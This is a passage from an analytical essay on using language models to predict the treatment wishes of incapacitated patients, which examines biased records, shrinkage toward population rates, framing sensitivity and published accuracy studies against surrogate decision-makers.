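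This resembles Beth's case, except that the false belief is about how he would feel. If he posted that he would rather die because he thought he would never enjoy anything again, he might value enjoying life, and treatment might serve that value. Or he might know that people adapt, and be horrified at the thought of becoming someone content with so little. His doctors would need to know his reasons to tell which was the case. S has no awareness, so S could not become content later.

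### Asking directly

A questionnaire can avoid many of these problems, because it can describe the situation, give the odds and ask for reasons. If S had answered one about tube feeding, nobody would need to infer her view from a remark about her grandmother. But the situation would have been hypothetical, and Earp and colleagues acknowledge that people don't always choose as they said they would, partly because they give answers they think others will approve of. S might also have ticked a box without imagining what life on a tube would be like. Few people ever fill in such a questionnaire, so the most relevant data will often be scarce.

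Choice experiments ask people to choose between packages instead of saying what matters to them. In one question, S might choose between two years of life at home and four years in a nursing home. Later questions would vary the number of years, the pain and the amount of help she would need. Statisticians can then estimate how much weight she gives to each feature:

P(chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*V*ₐ − *V*ᵦ))

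*V*ₐ and *V*ᵦ are the weighted totals for packages A and B. If each extra year adds 0.5 to a total and living at home adds 1, S would give up about two years of life to stay at home. Knowing this would be useful to her surrogates.

The estimate reflects S's values only if she took the choices seriously and the formula fits how she chooses. Someone playing a phone game in a waiting room may choose quickly and look only at the number of years. Someone who believes she has no right to trade away life would reject the exercise, but the app would still require her to press A or B. The designers also decide which features appear. If S cared most about whether her husband could remarry, and no package mentioned it, the experiment would produce precise weights only for things that mattered less to her.

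S's relatives could supply some of what all these sources leave out. Her husband saw her walk out to the garden, and her mother may know the tone of voice in which S agreed to things she didn't want. But Ahmad notes that surrogates often project their own hopes, fears and cultural expectations onto the patient. S's relatives would also probably be answering after her collapse, knowing what each answer would be used for. Her husband might remember the garden as proof that she dreaded living like that, while her mother might remember it as proof that she couldn't bear to think of anyone dying.

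### What more data would change

Earp and colleagues want to train the predictor on as much information as developers can safely and ethically gather. Whether that would help depends on what is wrong with the information.

Suppose developers could score each of Ms. P's posts from 0 to 10 for how much she seemed to enjoy her life. The score *r* of a single post would be

*r* = *v* + *b* + *e*

where *v* is how much she really enjoyed life, *b* is the amount by which she routinely brightened things up for her friends, and *e* is the random variation between posts. If *v* is 4 and *b* is 3, the average will settle near 7 however many posts they use. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 2, the typical error from chance alone is 2/√*n* for *n* independent posts. With 4 posts this is 1 point, and with 400 it is 0.1. The additional posts would therefore make the developers much more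 confident of a number that was 3 points too high.

More data of the same kind reduces chance errors but reinforces a consistent false impression. Records written for a different audience could help. If Ms. P wrote to her sister mostly when she was low, those messages might average 2, and the difference between 2 and 7 would at least show the developers that something was wrong. They couldn't simply take the midpoint, because the two distortions may not be equally large.

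Records of choices made under constraint can also mislead. If the bus driver declined treatments only because of distance and lost pay, ten more entries about declined treatments would strengthen the false impression that he dislikes treatment. A single note that he "would attend if closer" would be more useful than all ten. But if his preferences had adapted to what he could get, his records might not include that note, because he would no longer say he wanted to go.

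Missing evidence is the problem that more data could most obviously fix, as long as the new data cover the part of life that the records left out. Another five years of messages about milk would not fill the gap in S's records, but a recorded conversation between her and her husband about illness might.

People's values can change, so their past choices may not show what they value now. Ahmad describes a patient who at first chooses aggressive treatment but comes to prefer comfort as the illness progresses. If the model gives all her choices equal weight, it may present outdated values as current ones, which Ahmad calls the "frozen self" error. A longer record could make this worse, since most of it would be old. Dating each entry and giving recent ones more weight would help, though a recent entry from a week of panic may be less representative of her values than an older one.

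### Whose records are worst

These faults affect some people more than others. Ahmad warns that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients, and that a system might treat a patient's silence as consent. A woman who says nothing when a senior doctor proposes a treatment may agree, may think it rude to contradict him, or may be waiting to consult her family. If the doctor writes "patient agrees", the record will show a preference she may not hold.

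Ahmad illustrates the problem with do-not-resuscitate orders, under which staff do not try to restart a patient's heart. In the American studies Ahmad cites, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely to have these orders than white patients, for reasons that include historical mistrust and cultural differences. One Black patient might refuse an order because she believes every hour of life is sacred, while another might refuse because she suspects doctors who see the order will stop treating her at all. The second patient wants protection from neglect, and she might choose comfort over resuscitation if she trusted her doctors.

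An algorithm that learned only that Black patients tend to refuse DNR orders would treat the two women alike. Forcing it to recommend the orders at the same rate for every racial group wouldn't fix this because, as Ahmad argues, equal rates can hide real differences in what people want. Ahmad thinks a model based on a patient's own data would do much better. It wouldn't base its predictions on either woman's race, but if both records said only "refuses DNR", it still couldn't tell them apart. Ahmad's argument rests on earlier studies and imagined cases, so it is unknown how often a personalised predictor would make such mistakes.

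Ahmad also proposes that developers penalise a wrong recommendation against resuscitation more heavily than a wrong recommendation for it, since a family or clinician can still correct the second mistake. This is sensible where records are poor, but the model would recommend treatment more often and so be less accurate for patients who dreaded being kept alive, including those in the same poorly documented groups.

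Refolo and colleagues describe a study by Howard and colleagues in which 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a preference predictor. The surrogates' concerns were similar, and included bias against minority populations and the worry that hospitals might use predictors to limit expensive treatment.

People outside minority groups can also have poor records. A retired farmer who has never owned a smartphone may leave little data beyond a few clinic notes. Someone who speaks Bengali at home and halting English to her doctor may seem from her records to have simpler views than she has. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* raises the same problem for very young children, for whom a predictor might have only population data. When a patient's own data are thin, a predictor has to rely on other people's data, even if the result is still labelled as the patient's.

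Predictors may be less reliable for patients who have no relatives or friends to speak for them, although helping these patients is one of the best arguments for using predictors. Some of them will have left years of diaries and emails, but a man who has lost touch with everyone he knew may have had nobody to write to. He would also have no relative to point out errors in his records.

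## How much of a prediction comes from the person and how much from the model

If S wrote little about medical treatment, a personalised predictor has to combine her few remarks with what it learned from other people. A simple formula shows how this can work:

prediction = *w* × (rate in the person's data) + (1 − *w*) × (population rate)

*w* = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

Here, *n* is the number of relevant statements the person made, and *m* is the weight of the population rate. As *n* grows, *w*, the weight of the person's own statements, gets closer to 1 and the prediction depends more on the person.

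Suppose, with invented numbers, that S made five remarks about life support in her emails and that four of them favoured treatment. One was that her uncle's doctors gave up on him too soon. Her own rate is therefore 80%. Only 20% of women like her would want tube feeding, and the developers have set *m* at 20. This makes *w* 5/25, or 0.2, and the predicted chance that S would want tube feeding is

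0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%

The model predicts that S would refuse, although most of her own remarks favoured treatment. With more remarks in the same proportion, the prediction changes slowly:

| Remarks by S | Favouring treatment | *w* | Predicted chance that she wants tube feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0.20 | 32% |
| 10 | 8 | 0.33 | 40% |
| 20 | 16 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 25 | 20 | 0.56 | 53% |
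| 100 | 80 | 0.83 | 70% |

At the same 80% rate, S would need more than 20 remarks before the model predicted that she wanted tube feeding. Very few 26-year-olds have written that many emails about life support.

Setting *m* at 20 is like adding 20 imaginary remarks by women similar to S, 4 of them in favour of treatment, and counting all 25 together. Eight of the 25 are then in favour, or 32%.

Pulling the prediction towards the population rate is reasonable, because five remarks are weak evidence and S may have made them all in the month her uncle died. Statisticians call this shrinkage, and it usually makes predictions more accurate on average. The best value of *m* depends on how much people differ. In the standard version of this model, 20 is the right value if women's individual rates typically lie about 9 percentage points from the average of 20%, because a woman with a true rate of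 80% would then be extremely rare. If the typical distance were 23 points, *m* should be 2, and the predicted chance that S wants tube feeding, based on the same five remarks, would be 63%.

The prediction for S can therefore change from refusal to acceptance because other women turn out to differ more from one another, even if nobody learns anything new about S. Someone who thinks a correct prediction is enough can accept this, since the better value of *m* gives correct predictions more often. Anyone who claims that the prediction reflects S's own values will find it harder to accept.

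It is also unclear how much of the 32% comes from S. Her remarks supply 16 of the 32 points. But the model would have predicted 20% if she had written nothing, so her remarks raised the figure by only 12 points. At either figure, the prediction is that she would probably refuse, so if her family learns only that, her remarks make no difference to what they hear.

This formula only illustrates the problem, and language models don't compute it. They don't count remarks, and none of their settings corresponds exactly to *m*. The formula also gives every remark equal weight, but one sentence such as "I'd want a feeding tube even if I never woke up" should outweigh any number of vague ones, and a good language model might weigh it that way. Still, a predictor that learns from both S and other people needs some balance between them, and S doesn't choose that balance.

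### Whether a refusal shows a value or a fear

Even if a model gave S's own data all the weight (*w* = 1), what it had learned from other people could still affect the prediction, because a record of her choices doesn't show why she made them.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examined this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function, which describes what a person wants, and a planner, which describes how she turns her wants into actions. The planner includes any biases, fears and bad habits:

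behaviour = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour and has to infer both what she wants and how her wants lead to her choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that many different combinations of the two produce exactly the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what she would do in every situation does not determine what she wants. For example, a woman who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer tea and choose what she prefers, or prefer coffee and always choose what she likes less. She may also have no preference and reach for the tea automatically.

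Armstrong and Mindermann showed that looking for the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify what she wants. One very simple explanation is that she always does what she wants. The explanation that she always acts against her wants is almost as simple, though most people would dismiss it. A realistic account is probably more complicated than either, since it has to include the mistakes people actually make. To find it, an observer needs assumptions about how people's choices relate to their wants, which can't be learned from the choices alone.

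The needle patient shows why this matters in medicine. Suppose a man has refused three injections of antibiotics. At least three explanations fit, and they lead to different predictions about what he would do next:

| Explanation | Another injection | The same drug as a tablet | A drip while he is unconscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| He values avoiding drugs and acts on this | Refuses | Refuses | Against his values |
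| He values keeping his skin unbroken and acts on this | Refuses | Accepts | Against his values |
| He values recovering, but his fear of needles stops him | Refuses | Accepts | In line with his values |

Suppose a man has refused three injections. A model that predicts he will refuse a fourth will be right whatever his reason is. If a doctor offers him the same drug as a tablet and he takes it, he evidently doesn't object to the drug itself. He could still be refusing injections because he fears needles or because he believes his skin shouldn't be pierced. These reasons have different implications for whether to give him a drip when he needs one and nobody can ask him. The record would help more if someone had once offered him sedation before an injection, since a frightened man might have agreed.

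People usually settle such questions easily. If the man went pale and apologised to the nurse, almost everyone would conclude he was afraid, because people seldom apologise for their principles. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that this conclusion depends on something besides the man's behaviour, in this case a general belief about when people apologise, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is unreasonable. A language model's equivalent of that belief would come mostly from its base model. If the training text contained thousands of stories about needle phobia and very few about religious objections to piercing the skin, the model would probably treat his refusals as fear, even if he belonged to one of the few groups with such an objection.

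A defender of the personalised predictor could reply that S's husband also relies on general knowledge when he interprets her. If she wrote that needing someone to wash her would drive her mad, he would know that she wasn't predicting a mental illness. He learned this use of "mad" from other people, but the feeling she expressed was still hers. This is a good reply, but the formula uses other people's data differently. Its population rate pulls the prediction towards refusal whatever S wrote, while her husband uses what he knows about people to understand her words and would reach a different conclusion if she had written something else.

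The reply is weaker when a person's words or choices fit two explanations equally well. The man's three refusals are as consistent with fear as with a belief about his skin. If the model chooses between these explanations using other people's stories, those stories determine his treatment.

This problem is particularly serious for Earp and colleagues, because they want the predictor to follow a patient's deeper values and set aside irrational fears. The predictor would then have to distinguish those values from those fears whenever they conflict, which is often unnecessary when predicting only choices.

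It is also different from uncertainty. Rzepiński and colleagues objected that a personalised predictor works by analogy, so its predictions of a patient's preferences can never be certain, whereas gene therapy relies on known causes. Earp and colleagues rightly reply that hardly any medical decision is certain, and that relatives can't offer certainty either. But more evidence usually makes an uncertain prediction more reliable, and another hundred refused injections would give the model no evidence of why the man refused them.

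### When a fine-tuned model falls back on its base

In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox worry that even after fine-tuning on a patient's data, a model may give the same answers as its base model. Those answers would then reflect the most common view in the base model's training text, even if the patient held the opposite view. They add that the model might still use the patient's favourite words and phrases, so its answers could sound like hers to her family even when they didn't reflect her wishes.

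Fine-tuning could easily have this result, because most of S's text has nothing to do with treatment. Suppose she left 200,000 words of email, of which 400 were about illness. Nearly all the training would teach the model how she wrote about work, food and her friends. In the formula, *n* would be very large for her style and very small for her treatment preferences. The model could sound almost exactly like her and still give the base model's answer about feeding tubes.

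Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem that developers can address by changing fine-tuning settings. Some methods favour the original training and others the new text. They quote another commentator, Lukas Meier, who says "let's build them and find out", and they say that without tests anyone's view of the outcome is speculation.

They are right that the balance can shift, but shifting it has drawbacks. If developers train the model on S's 400 words many times, it may learn to repeat her remark about her uncle without applying it to a new situation. Starke and Jox also cite early research in which language models remained inconsistent about moral statements after fine-tuning. Developers would presumably choose the settings that worked best for a group of volunteers. Those settings could still be wrong for S if she had written much less than the volunteers had, or differed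 more from other people.

The formula also makes the base model's contribution look better founded than it may be. The formula's population rate is supposed to describe women like S, and a survey could measure it, but nobody has designed a base model's tendencies to match any group of patients. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes how those tendencies arise. Developers first select a huge body of text and remove material they consider inappropriate. After the initial training, contractors write examples of good answers, and human raters rank the model's answers so that further training can favour the ones they liked. For InstructGPT, a model related to GPT-4, OpenAI used only about 40 contractors.

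Yu and colleagues use the example of a 14-year-old boy who is short but healthy. Growth hormone might make him slightly taller, but it would require daily injections and carry a small risk of side effects. GPT-4's default recommendation for him would reflect both its training text and its later training. Yu and colleagues instructed it to consider the case as the boy's doctor, as an insurance company and as his parents, and showed that a user can steer the model towards each party's values. This suggests that a model could also be steered towards S's values, but an instruction to answer "as S would" gives it much less information than it seems to, because the model still has to get its idea of S from another source.

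### Four models and the same patient's statement

One way to separate the person's contribution from the model's is to give the model the same case with and without information about what the person values. Basu (2026) did this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* with four language models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to recommend treatment to a doctor rather than predict what the patient would choose.

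Basu used two cases based on notes about patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people with low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. In the control version of each case, Basu wrote in the prompt that the patient had stated no preferences. In the other twelve versions, the patient made a statement about one of six subjects, such as risk or cost. For example, in one version the patient put quality of life before length of life, and in the opposite version the patient wanted the longest life possible whatever the side effects. Basu ran all thirteen versions of both cases on four models, for a total of 104 trials.

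Each model recommended a treatment and scored its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu's sensitivity index is the average change from the control score, divided by 4, the largest change the scale allows. For eight of the twelve statements, Basu also specified in advance whether the score should rise or fall.

| Model | Score with no stated preferences | Average change in points | Index | Changes in the expected direction |
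|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |

(Basu also describes these changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which doesn't match the index of 0.13 to 0.27.)

The defaults differed by up to 1.5 points, which is more than the average effect of a patient's statement on any of the models. So a hospital's choice of software could affect the recommendation more than what the patient said. The comparison is rough, because each model assigned its own scores, and one model's 3 may describe the same treatment as another's 2. But the differences in the defaults didn't come from the patients, who were identical across models.

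In every trial with a stated preference, all four models' responses recorded the patient's values as acknowledged, but the prompt had told the models to integrate any stated values into their reasoning and included a field for reporting this. So if a predictor's output included the explanation that S would refuse tube feeding "because she valued independence", her family couldn't take that as proof that this value had affected the prediction. When Basu made GPT-5.2 list the patient's values before giving its recommendation, its index fell from 0.17 to 0.15. Making it score each treatment against several criteria raised the index to 0.23, but none of the six techniques Basu tried produced a statistically significant improvement.

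The index makes the models look less responsive than they were. A score that starts at 2 can rise by three points but fall by only one. If half the statements should raise the score and half should lower it, the average change can't exceed 2 points, or 0.5 on the index, wherever the score starts. Basu also didn't expect four of the twelve statements to change the score, so an index of 0.27 is a substantial response. Nobody established how far the recommendations should have moved. A patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whether she prefers a long life or a comfortable one.

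Basu calls the work a pilot, with two cases and one run of each version. It can't show how well a personalised predictor would work, because an adviser may have good medical reasons to keep to its recommendation, while a predictor should drop its default once the patient's own evidence is good enough. But developers would build such a predictor on a similar model, and the results suggest they should measure that model's defaults first.

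### Twenty choices about kidneys

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a language model can learn one person's moral preferences. They used an earlier survey in which 132 people each considered 40 pairs of imaginary patients and had to choose which patient in each pair would receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many children depended on them.

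For each respondent, Dickerson and colleagues put 20 of the choices into a language model's prompt and asked it to predict the other 20 as if it were that person. They compared its accuracy with its accuracy when it had seen none of the choices. They also trained two small models on the same 20 choices, separately for each respondent. One was a decision tree, which sorts cases with a short series of yes-or-no questions, and the other was a small neural network. These are the results for some of the eight language models and for the two small models when respondents had to choose one of the patients:

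| Model | Accuracy without the person's choices | Accuracy with 20 of the person's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 54% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 77% |
| Neural network fitted to the person | – | 82% |

Four of the eight language models became more accurate, four became less accurate, and the average change was close to zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, by about 6 points. When respondents could also choose to flip a coin, the fitted neural network was right 76% of the time, and no language model did better than 55%.

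The small models show that 20 choices contained enough information to predict a person's other choices fairly well. The language models had the same information but mostly failed to benefit from it. DeepSeek-V3 became 6 points less accurate with the examples, so they must have changed some of its predictions. A developer who checked only whether S's data affected the output might therefore conclude that the model had learned something about S when it had merely become less accurate.

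The small models had an advantage that they wouldn't have with S's emails. Every case consisted of the same three facts, expressed as numbers, and the researchers had already decided that these facts mattered. A decision tree can't read an email. But within this narrow task, the small models had no earlier training on other people's text, so if the neural network predicted that someone would favour parents over younger patients, it had learned this from that person's choices. The prediction might still not show *why* she favoured parents, which could be concern for the children or guilt about her own children.

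Dickerson and colleagues also fine-tuned four language models on all the respondents together, using 30 choices from each of the 132 people (3,960 in all), and tested them on the remaining 10. One model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58% to 77%. Before training, the models chose lighter drinkers less often than people did, and afterwards their choices were much closer to people's. This supports the claim by Earp and colleagues that training can override a base model's tendencies. But the training used thousands of choices from many people, and the result was closer to a predictor of the population than to a model of any one person.

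The pooled results also suggest that personal data may add little when people mostly agree. A small neural network trained on everyone's choices was right 77% of the time, compared with 82% for networks fitted to one person each. Decision trees did no better when fitted to one person at a time (77%) than when trained on everyone's choices (78%). The tests used different choices, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, most of what made these respondents predictable seems to have been common to all of them.

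Language models also had trouble representing people who disagree with the majority or can't decide. In another part of the study, using 14 pairs of patients, about 17% of people's answers differed from the most common human answer. When the researchers asked a single model the same questions 60 times, between 0.2% and 6% of its answers differed from its own most common answer. So if 20% of women like S would want tube feeding, a language model might still predict refusal nearly every time. The fine-tuned models sometimes chose to flip a coin, but they did so in less than a quarter of the cases in which the person had. If S was torn about tube feeding, a model like this would probably have predicted that she had a definite preference.

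Most of these language models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may make better use of examples. The kind of data may matter too. The Stanford and Google DeepMind researchers gave models two-hour interviews with people, and the models reproduced those people's survey answers well, perhaps because an interview includes reasons that a list of choices leaves out. The kidney results show only that including relevant personal data in the prompt doesn't guarantee a personal prediction.

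### When the wording changes the answer

The phrasing of a question can also affect a prediction, even though it has nothing to do with the patient. In a 2024 reply to the proposal for a personalised predictor, Sharadin pointed out that politeness, sophistication and choice of words often have large effects on a language model's output, even when they seem irrelevant to the content. He doubted that developers could find a prompt that brought out the model's *actual* prediction about a patient.

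Sharadin questions whether a model has one real prediction, not just whether its predictions are accurate. If a model predicts that S would refuse when a doctor asks about "artificial nutrition" and accept when her mother asks about "feeding her", there may be no fact about which answer is the model's real prediction, because each is just what the model produces for that prompt. If her husband's opinion changed in the same way, the family could ask him to think again and say what he really believed.

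Dickerson and colleagues measured some of these effects. They changed the order of the questions, described patient B before patient A, or removed the earlier questions and answers from the model's input. None of this should affect who receives the kidney. These are the shares of the 14 cases in which a model's preferred patient changed:

| Model | Different order of questions | Patient B described first | Earlier answers removed |
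|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 14% | 36% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 0% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Almost all the changes occurred when the patients had different numbers of dependent children, a factor the models did not weigh consistently. When the patients differed only in age or drinking, the models chose the same patient however the researchers presented the case. Wording therefore seems to matter most where the model has no strong tendency either way. A predictor might give consistent answers about a treatment that nearly everyone wants but inconsistent ones about a feeding tube for S, the kind of case her family needs help with.

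Earp and colleagues reply that framing affects people too. Besides testing prompts, developers could train the people who will write them, or combine the answers to several versions of a question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that some models are already much steadier than others, at least in simple cases.

Combining the answers would give S's family a single figure, but might hide how much it depended on the developers' choice of phrasings. Suppose that ten phrasings mentioning "starvation" give an average 60% chance that S would want tube feeding, and ten mentioning "prolonging life by machine" give 30%. The average of all twenty is 45%. With fifteen of the first kind and five of the second, it would have been 52.5%, which would have changed the predicted choice. It would be more honest to report the range from 30% to 60% and say that S's emails are not enough to predict the choice.

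### Comparing predictions with and without the person's data

S can't confirm what she would have wanted, so nobody can check directly whether a prediction about her is correct. But developers can find out how much it depends on her data without knowing the right answer. They can ask the question once with her emails and once without them. They should also try it with a stranger's emails, because any personal text might affect the output. With invented numbers, the results could look like this:

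| Text the model receives | Predicted chance that S would want tube feeding |
|---|---|
| No personal text | 25% |
| A stranger's emails | 38% |
| S's emails | 40% |

S's emails appear to have raised the prediction by 15 points, but a stranger's emails raised it by 13, so only 2 of the 15 points seem to come from anything particular to S. Perhaps reading about anyone's friends and holidays makes the model more likely to predict that the person would want to live. If S's emails had produced a prediction of 80%, and several strangers' emails had left it below 40%, her family would have much better reason to think that the model was responding to her.

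Such a test measures how much her text influenced the prediction, but the text with the most influence may not show what she valued. The 80% might depend on the song lyrics she liked to quote. Developers could check this by removing parts of her text and running the model again. If removing the lyrics lowered the prediction to 35%, and removing her remark about her uncle made no difference, the prediction would have come from her emails but not from evidence of her values.

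The opposite check is to keep S's emails the same and change the base model. If one company's model predicts that she would accept tube feeding and another's predicts that she would refuse, the emails can't explain the difference. Her husband and parents might each prefer the model whose prediction matched their own view, but neither side could use S's own words to justify choosing one model over the other.

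## What accuracy tests have found and what they can show about ownership

S can't say whether a prediction about her is right, so researchers test predictors on people who can still speak for themselves. They usually compare the predictors with surrogates, who are right about 68% of the time, according to a 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler. Some models are now about as accurate.

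### How often surrogates are right

The studies behind the 68% use much the same method. Researchers describe an imagined illness to someone who can still make decisions and ask which treatments she would want. Separately, they ask her surrogate, often her husband, to predict her answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes one scenario in which a stroke has left the person in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months she is unlikely to wake. The question is whether she would have told her doctor to try to revive her if her heart stopped. The surrogate's prediction counts as correct if it matches her own answer.

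The review combined 16 studies, with 151 scenarios and 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs. More than 90% of the scenarios involved life-sustaining treatment. According to a summary in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, surrogates were right 79% of the time in scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58% of the time in scenarios about dementia. Surrogates making real decisions may do worse than either figure, because they have to take in the medical facts while frightened or grieving.

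In these studies, surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin appointed by law, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites later research with similar results. Talking about the end of life seemed only to make surrogates less likely to say they didn't know.

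One reason may be that people assume their partners think as they do. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in romantic relationships to make imagined end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. Participants predicted that their partner would decide much as they themselves did.

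A husband who predicts his wife's treatment choice from his own preference can often be right without knowing anything about her. If 70% of people would refuse a treatment, and couples agreed no more often than strangers, his preference would match hers 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). So a surrogate's correct answer may not come from knowledge of the patient.

### A rule that uses no personal data

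The husband would do better to forget his own preference and always predict refusal. He would then be right 70% of the time, two points better than the average surrogate in the review, though he would be wrong about every woman who wanted the treatment. Compare this rule with an invented predictor that is right about 70% of the people in each group:

| Predictor | Right about the 70 people who refuse | Right about the 30 who accept | Accuracy |
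|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts refusal | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Responds to each person | 49 | 21 | 70% |

The two predictors have the same accuracy, but only the second can distinguish people who would accept the treatment from those who would not. For someone who would accept it, the first predictor is never correct, while the second has a 70% chance of being correct.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule almost as simple as this one. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could apply it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. The scenarios were probably easier than average, which would explain why surrogates did better than 68%. The rule used the patient's medical situation but no other information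 about the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues acknowledged that it failed to identify the Americans who would want treatment even in a coma.

People agree even more on questions close to S's. *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life* reports a survey of 1,430 people in Switzerland aged 58 and over, 92.2% of whom said they would forgo life-prolonging treatment if there was a high risk of permanent mental incapacity. A rule that always predicted refusal would therefore be right 92.2% of the time, but wrong about roughly 110 of these people.

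A personalised predictor could hardly beat that figure, even if it was very good. Imagine that the same rate held for women like S, and that a model reading their emails was right about 90% of those who would refuse and 90% of those who would accept. Among 1,000 women, the results would be:

| | Would refuse | Would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts refusal | 830 | 8 |
| Model predicts acceptance | 92 | 70 |

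The model is right 90% of the time, so an accuracy test would rank it below the rule. If it predicted that S would accept tube feeding, although most women like her would refuse, that prediction would be right for only 70 of the 162 women for whom the model made it, or 43%. Earp and colleagues use this same case to show the advantage of their design.

The family would still have learned a lot from her emails, which raised the chance that she would accept from about 8% to 43%. A model that weighted the base rate properly, as in the formula for combining personal and population data, would estimate 43% and therefore predict refusal. Its score on a test that counted only right and wrong answers would not reflect what it had learned about her.

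### Predicting who wants resuscitation

Starke and colleagues built the first working predictor of this kind with machine learning. Their study, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), used the answers of 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a European survey on ageing. The models predicted only whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart and breathing stopped.

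One of the three models used demographic facts, and another used data that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records. The third, which the researchers called personalised, also used richer information about the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, on people whose answers were not used in training. All three models predicted participants' answers more accurately than the participants' own partners did. This comparison is more convincing than one with the 68% from the review, because the partners and the models were predicting the same people's answers to the same question.

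It is harder to tell how much the models improved on the base rate. In *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, which draws on the same Swiss survey, 58.6% of respondents wanted CPR. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* gives 65.2%, after weighting the answers to represent the population. The samples differ slightly from the one Starke and colleagues used, but always predicting "yes" would probably have been right about 59% to 65% of the time. Using data about each person would then have raised the best model's accuracy by between 5 and 12 percentage points.

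Even the third model is personalised only in a limited sense. It used more information about each participant than the other two, but it is still a population predictor, because it learned what that information implied from other participants' answers. It differs greatly from the language model that Earp and colleagues want to adapt to one patient's writing, though they cite the third model as an early success for their approach. The demographic model also beat the partners, so a model can be more accurate than a surrogate without using anything particular to the patient.

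The answers may also rest on a mistake. Only 9.3% of respondents knew that a 70-year-old whose heart stops outside hospital has at most a 25% chance of surviving to go home. Those who knew were about 18 percentage points less likely to want CPR, after adjusting for social, regional and health differences. They may differ in other ways that explain this gap, but some respondents probably said yes because they thought CPR usually works. A model that predicts their yes is still scored as correct, even if their values would have led them to refuse once they knew the odds.

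### Learning from a person's own choices

In August 2026, Thiha and colleagues came closer to a personalised predictor with a model trained on patients' answers to medical dilemmas. Surrogates correctly predicted 55.0% of the patients' choices on their own and 61.7% with the model's help. The model was also 15 points more accurate with the dilemma answers than with only the patients' ratings of their own values.

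That last result gives some reason to doubt that accuracy and ownership go together. When a patient rates independence as very important, she comes close to endorsing it as a value. Her answers to dilemmas show what she would choose, for whatever reason. The dilemmas were less direct evidence of her values, yet they gave better predictions. They may have captured values she couldn't easily put into a rating. Or they may have resembled the test questions, so the model could do well by matching one choice to another.

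Other results depend on how much people differ. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 some of the treatment choices of synthetic patients and asked it to predict others. It was right about 70% of the time. In an experiment that varied the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten and then levelled off. But *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, points out that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which patients had similar preferences, and considers it unclear whether a model could predict the choices of individuals who differ. In the kidney experiment by Dickerson and colleagues, where people did differ, seeing 20 of a person's own choices did not reliably improve most language models' predictions.

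NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a tool that researchers in Singapore are developing along these lines. It learns a user's priorities from a series of scenarios, then suggests treatments in new ones and shows which values lie behind each suggestion. In an early prototype, participants and the system agreed 86.7% of the time. This is well above 68%, but agreement can mean different things. The system predicted a participant's choice if she made it before seeing the suggestion, but if she saw a sensible suggestion first and went along with it, the system may have shaped her choice.

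### The figure of 85%

Writers on predictors most often quote a result from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), the interview study from Stanford and Google DeepMind. An AI interviewer asked each participant about their life story and their views on society. The researchers then put the whole transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate the person, and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

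The model gave the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time. Two weeks later, participants answered the questions again, and they agreed with their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time. Park and colleagues divided the first figure by the second to get what they call normalised accuracy:

68.85% / 81.25% ≈ 0.85

The 85% means that the model matched people's answers 85% as well as people repeated their own, not that it was right 85% of the time. Careful readers on both sides have misread it. Earp and colleagues cite it in 2026 as an accuracy of "about 85%", and Marchegiani, who argues against them, writes that the model was right 84% of the time.

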